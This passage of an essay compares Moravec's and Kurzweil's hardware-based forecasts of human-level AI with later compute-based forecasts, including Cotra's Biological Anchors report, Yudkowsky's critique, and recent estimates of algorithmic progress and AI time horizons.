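Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 for 2026. At the card's October price, that is about 4,000 times too high for 32-bit arithmetic and about 240 times too high for 4-bit. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would roughly halve both gaps, but adding the cost of the rest of the computer would widen them again. His specialized chips can't close the gap, because the card is already a specialized chip. The card's price-performance also fell by half in the year when his curve had price-performance more than doubling.

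Moravec's forecast has held up much better. At 4-bit precision, $1,000 already buys more than his 10^14 operations per second, and at 32-bit precision it buys a little over a quarter of that figure. His "before 2030" could still turn out right at 32-bit precision if card prices come back down.

Moravec thought a brain-level machine needed 100 million megabytes of memory, about 6,000 times the 16,000 megabytes in the RTX 5080. His rule of one megabyte per MIPS has failed badly for this kind of chip.

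### What an error in the brain estimate costs

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that if his brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a million times too low, about fifteen years later. He reasoned that a thousandfold increase in computing power requires ten doublings, which take ten years at one a year, or eight if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

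But if price-performance doubles only every two to two and a half years, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast date by 20 to 25 years, and a millionfold error by 40 to 50.

The actual pace has been closer to this than to Kurzweil's. The increase from 2.5 × 10^9 on his curve for 2000 to 2.8 × 10^13 in 2026 is 13.5 doublings in 26 years, or one every 23 months. This figure is rough because it compares different kinds of machine and ends during a price spike. Counting 4-bit operations shortens the doubling time to about 18 months, but overstates the newer hardware's performance.

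At 23 months per doubling, the 200-fold difference between the two men's brain estimates of the late 1990s moves the forecast date by nearly 15 years, so both forecasts depended heavily on the estimate. Kurzweil's hardware date is still roughly right only because he later lowered his estimate from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14, which a $1,000 machine roughly reaches in the 2020s.

### What machines can do in 2026

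In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of 2029, which he had first published 25 years earlier. That date looks good for intellectual work. AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject, prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the 2008 article, however, Kurzweil expected machines to have the full range of human skills, including physical movement, within a quarter of a century. Robots have a long way to go to meet that forecast by 2033.

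Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasons for it. Computing power per dollar fell far behind his forecast, but this mattered little because the leading AI systems run in data centers, not on $1,000 machines. Developers created the software by training large neural networks, mostly on text, rather than by scanning brains as he had expected.

The 2001 essay does contain something close to this, as a less favored alternative. Kurzweil suggested training massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all of the world's literature. This describes what happened better than his plan to copy the brain does, and his date was only a few years early.

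Moravec's robots are well behind schedule. Robot vacuum cleaners became ordinary household goods, much as he pictured them, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. But he expected the next step, perhaps by 2010, to be a person-sized robot that could do almost any simple chore, and households still can't buy a reliable one. Computing power is not the obstacle he thought it was. He estimated that this robot, which he compared to a lizard, would need 5,000 MIPS. By his own conversion, an RTX 5080 graphics card is well above even the level he set for a monkey.

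Moravec did better on the order in which abilities would arrive. In the 1998 paper, he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorization lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. Machines have since become very strong at proving theorems, while robots still have trouble with manual tasks. He seems to have misplaced social interaction, at least in writing, since chatbots became good at conversation long before robots could tidy a kitchen.

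The landscape also conflicts with Moravec's plan for building robots, in which general abstract reasoning comes last. He argued that the symbols in a reasoning program mean nothing until a person interprets them, and that a robot's working simulation of the physical world would connect them to the things they represent. Developers have since built programs that reason abstractly about mathematics and software without first building such a robot.

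## What did later compute-based forecasts keep and change?

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when a cheap machine could run a humanlike mind. Later forecasters kept their brain estimates and price curves, but the best-known forecast of the early 2020s was about when somebody could afford to train such a mind. Readers of Moravec's 1998 paper had already raised two of the issues behind this change when they asked whether AI lacked computing power and why anyone would wait for that power to become cheap.

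### Hanson's and Villa's questions

Moravec had blamed AI's slow progress on the 1 MIPS available to a typical researcher's program. Hanson pointed out that this oddly implied funders could speed up progress by firing almost all researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Progress had tracked computing speed in chess, vision and speech recognition, but Hanson suspected a selection effect. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast machines, and had instead chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge. Moravec had given no evidence that faster machines would help with those problems.

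Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford supercomputers, and that the unusual parallel machines some laboratories got were hard to use. He had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. He agreed that human-level AI would need trillions of bytes of knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second, and he hoped that a growing robot industry would pay for gathering the knowledge. Developers have since turned the problem of supplying knowledge into one of computing power. They train language models on huge amounts of text, which takes huge amounts of computing.

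A few days later, Moravec turned Hanson's suggestion into a small model. A workstation costs $100,000 a year and starts at 100 MIPS, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The same total amount of computing goes to fewer and fewer people:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Full AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | Year 19 |
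| 125 | 8 workstations | Year 17 |
| 10 | A $10 million supercomputer | Year 14 |

Moravec didn't recommend the last option because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in 14 years. Discoveries depend partly on luck, he argued, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a production function showing how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

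David Villa, who commented alongside Hanson, asked why not spend $20 million on a brain-scale supercomputer right away. He argued that it would prove human-level AI was possible, and that a $30 or $40 million machine might surpass people and design cheaper successors. Moravec replied that the real cost would be hundreds of millions, and that few people outside the field believed it would pay off. He preferred to wait because computing power grows only linearly with spending but exponentially with time. AI companies eventually did something closer to Villa's plan, with much larger sums.

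The 1998 paper already contained a good reason for doing so. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. Copying weakens his own case against using a supercomputer because it spreads the cost over every copy.

Moravec did not include the computation needed for training in his forecast. By his figures, it would have been modest. A machine a thousand times as fast as his 10^14 instructions per second would perform about 3 × 10^24 instructions in a year.

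### The Biological Anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put training at the center of the calculation. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method estimates the training compute as follows:

1. Start with the brain. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's figure, and raised it to 10^16 because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains.
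2. Estimate the size of a neural network that runs at this speed. Cotra's central figure was 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the brain has connections.
3. Estimate how much experience a network of this size needs, using the way that data requirements grew with size in existing networks.
4. Multiply:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

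Cotra calls the length of a trial the effective horizon. It is how long the system has to act before its trainers can tell how well it did. With trials of about 32 seconds, her median for the total is 10^31 operations, which implies about 3 × 10^13 trials. Short trials may be enough if a system can learn to write books by learning to write good sentences, but training takes vastly more computation if it can learn only from the success or failure of whole books. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

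She therefore used three horizons and added three other ways of estimating training compute from biology. The weights below come from *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the report.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, trials of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, trials of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
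| Long horizon | The same, trials of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | Long trials, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain over a human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says in *Grokking bioanchors*, its guide to the report, that the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. Moravec had used a cruder form of the evolution argument in his replies to Hanson. He reasoned that nature had produced intelligence in at most 10^18 "survival experiments", so engineers should be able to do it with a feasible amount of trial and error.

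The last step is to estimate when someone could afford the training. In Astral Codex Ten's round numbers, one dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic progress to halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. By 2040, cheaper computing and better algorithms would each have cut the cost by a factor of about 256. This would bring it down to $150 billion, within the largest budget, which would be about $180 billion. Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

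This is still recognizably Moravec's method, and errors in the target affect the forecast date just as little. At the rates above, a tenfold error in the required training compute moves the date by only about two and a half years.

The biggest change is that the later forecasts are based on the computation needed to train a system instead of the speed needed to run it. With the shortest of the three horizons, training takes as many operations as the finished system would perform in 30 million years. By 2022 a Japanese supercomputer could do 10^17 operations per second, ten times the running speed that Cotra thought necessary, but it would have needed 3 million years for the training. If she was even roughly right, it is not surprising that the first brain-scale supercomputers did not produce human-level AI.

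Cotra's method also removes much of the gap between when the hardware is available and when the capability arrives, because the training run produces the software. Much of the guesswork about software becomes guesswork about the horizon, where choosing a year rather than half a minute changes the answer by a factor of 10 million.

Cotra also replaced the $1,000 machine with the largest project that anyone would pay for, which she thought might eventually cost 1 percent of a country's GDP. This change makes the forecast date earlier, while counting the computation needed for training makes it later.

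### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he saw no reason to think they use computation in a similar way.

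On his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. The brain is evidence of how much computing evolution needed, but weak evidence of how much engineers will need. He also thought AI would probably come sooner than Cotra estimated, because researchers would look for methods that needed less computing than the one she had assumed.

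The most popular reply came from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as arguing that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labor had grown by only a few, so computing probably explained more of the progress. Many software advances also depend on computing, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and use methods that would not have worked on smaller machines. Shulman was describing roughly the production function Hanson asked for in 1998, with computing, labor and time as inputs.

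This is a good answer to the comparison with 20 watts, because more computation tends to improve a neural network in a way that extra electricity alone does not. But it supports only the half of Cotra's method that uses growth in computing to predict progress. It doesn't show that human-level AI arrives at any particular multiple of the brain's computation.

Christiano offered some evidence from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computing by far more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware contributed more. But he added that the old programs could not reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware, and by that measure software mattered far more.

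Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of brain comparisons in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that by the time somebody can afford Cotra's enormous training run, somebody will probably have either done it or found a cheaper way, so her calculation gives something like a latest likely date. This is the most defensible version of the argument, though it assumes the training run would work. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive, even though he took it to mean 2010 to 2020. Moravec actually gave dates of about 2028 to 2038, which strengthens Karnofsky's point.

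Yudkowsky also complained that Cotra's median fell about thirty years in the future. He cited a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that AI forecasts always do. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts don't fit this law very well. In 1988 Moravec forecast human-level AI in 40 to 50 years, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 was thirty years away when he first published it, but he has not changed it since.

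### Why Cotra's date came out too late

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asked why even that looked late, using John Crox's comparison of the report's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

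She was fairly close on spending and prices. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year. The measured rate was about 200 percent, or a tripling each year. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she expected progress on a broad task to be harder. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because researchers had already made most of the easy gains in image recognition. Cotra had warned readers that she had thought about this part of the model least.

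In the earlier example, if algorithms improve threefold a year and everything else stays the same, the training run of 10^33 operations becomes affordable around 2030 instead of 2040. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, he also got 2030.

Alexander concluded that Cotra's approach was largely sound but that one bad number had made its forecast wrong. He saw no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected to make her calculation irrelevant. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that "reasoning models" were such a paradigm. Since 2024, developers have trained these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which improves results by using more computing while the model runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account, reporting that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast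 in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

Yudkowsky's own wording favors his defenders here. He had written that even a small shift within neural-network methods would invalidate Cotra's figures if it cut costs faster than halving them in two years, and a threefold gain every year easily does that. He was less successful in suspecting that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict text from its codebase before any reinforcement learning. Their error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. (Yudkowsky was talking about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, so this is not a clean test.)

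Yudkowsky's defenders also objected to averaging the six anchors. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor happens in nematode worms, and they saw little reason to trust the other results of a method that gives weight to such a figure. Alexander replied that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This eases the concern about averaging, but the forecast still depends on the brain estimate that Yudkowsky rejected.

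### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves still differ a lot. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Alexander used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured it directly by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

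The small size of their experiments may explain the low result. Many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* This also makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and computing. If a better method helps only in a very large training run, the gain requires both the method and the larger run, much as Shulman argued.

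Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, takes a similar view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but that computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

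The figure of 10^26 operations is less than a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's short-horizon estimate, but her estimate assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after six years 10^26 operations would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 with 2020 methods. If they became six times as efficient each year, the equivalent would be about 5 × 10^30, or half of her estimate. Her lowest estimate for a brain-sized network may therefore have been reasonable or hundreds of times too high, depending on which measurement of algorithmic progress is right.

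### Forecasts without the brain

Some economic models still use a brain estimate, including *GATE*, but newer forecasts of when AI will reach a given level often leave it out. The AI Futures Model, for instance, relies on the time horizon of AI systems, meaning how long a human expert would take to do the tasks they can complete. In its simplest form, such a forecast uses the same formula as Moravec's:

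year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(time horizon needed ÷ time horizon now)

Later forecasts replaced the brain estimate with a guess about the time horizon needed for human-level AI. Researchers measure what AI systems can do, so forecasters don't have to work out how much computing power matches a neuron. These forecasts are just as sensitive to the doubling time, though. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of an unusually large jump in capability, considers what would happen if the time horizon began to double every month. Seven doublings from 87 hours would give 11,136 hours, taking AI systems from two-week tasks to five-year tasks by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely but not impossible.

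The measurements are also becoming less reliable as AI systems improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from their own tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One reason may be that the computing used to run a model matters again, as it did for Moravec and Kurzweil. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more computing on a task, far beyond the most they used on any one task during training. What such a model can do depends partly on how much computing its user is willing to pay for, so a test with a fixed computing budget may miss abilities that a larger budget would reveal.
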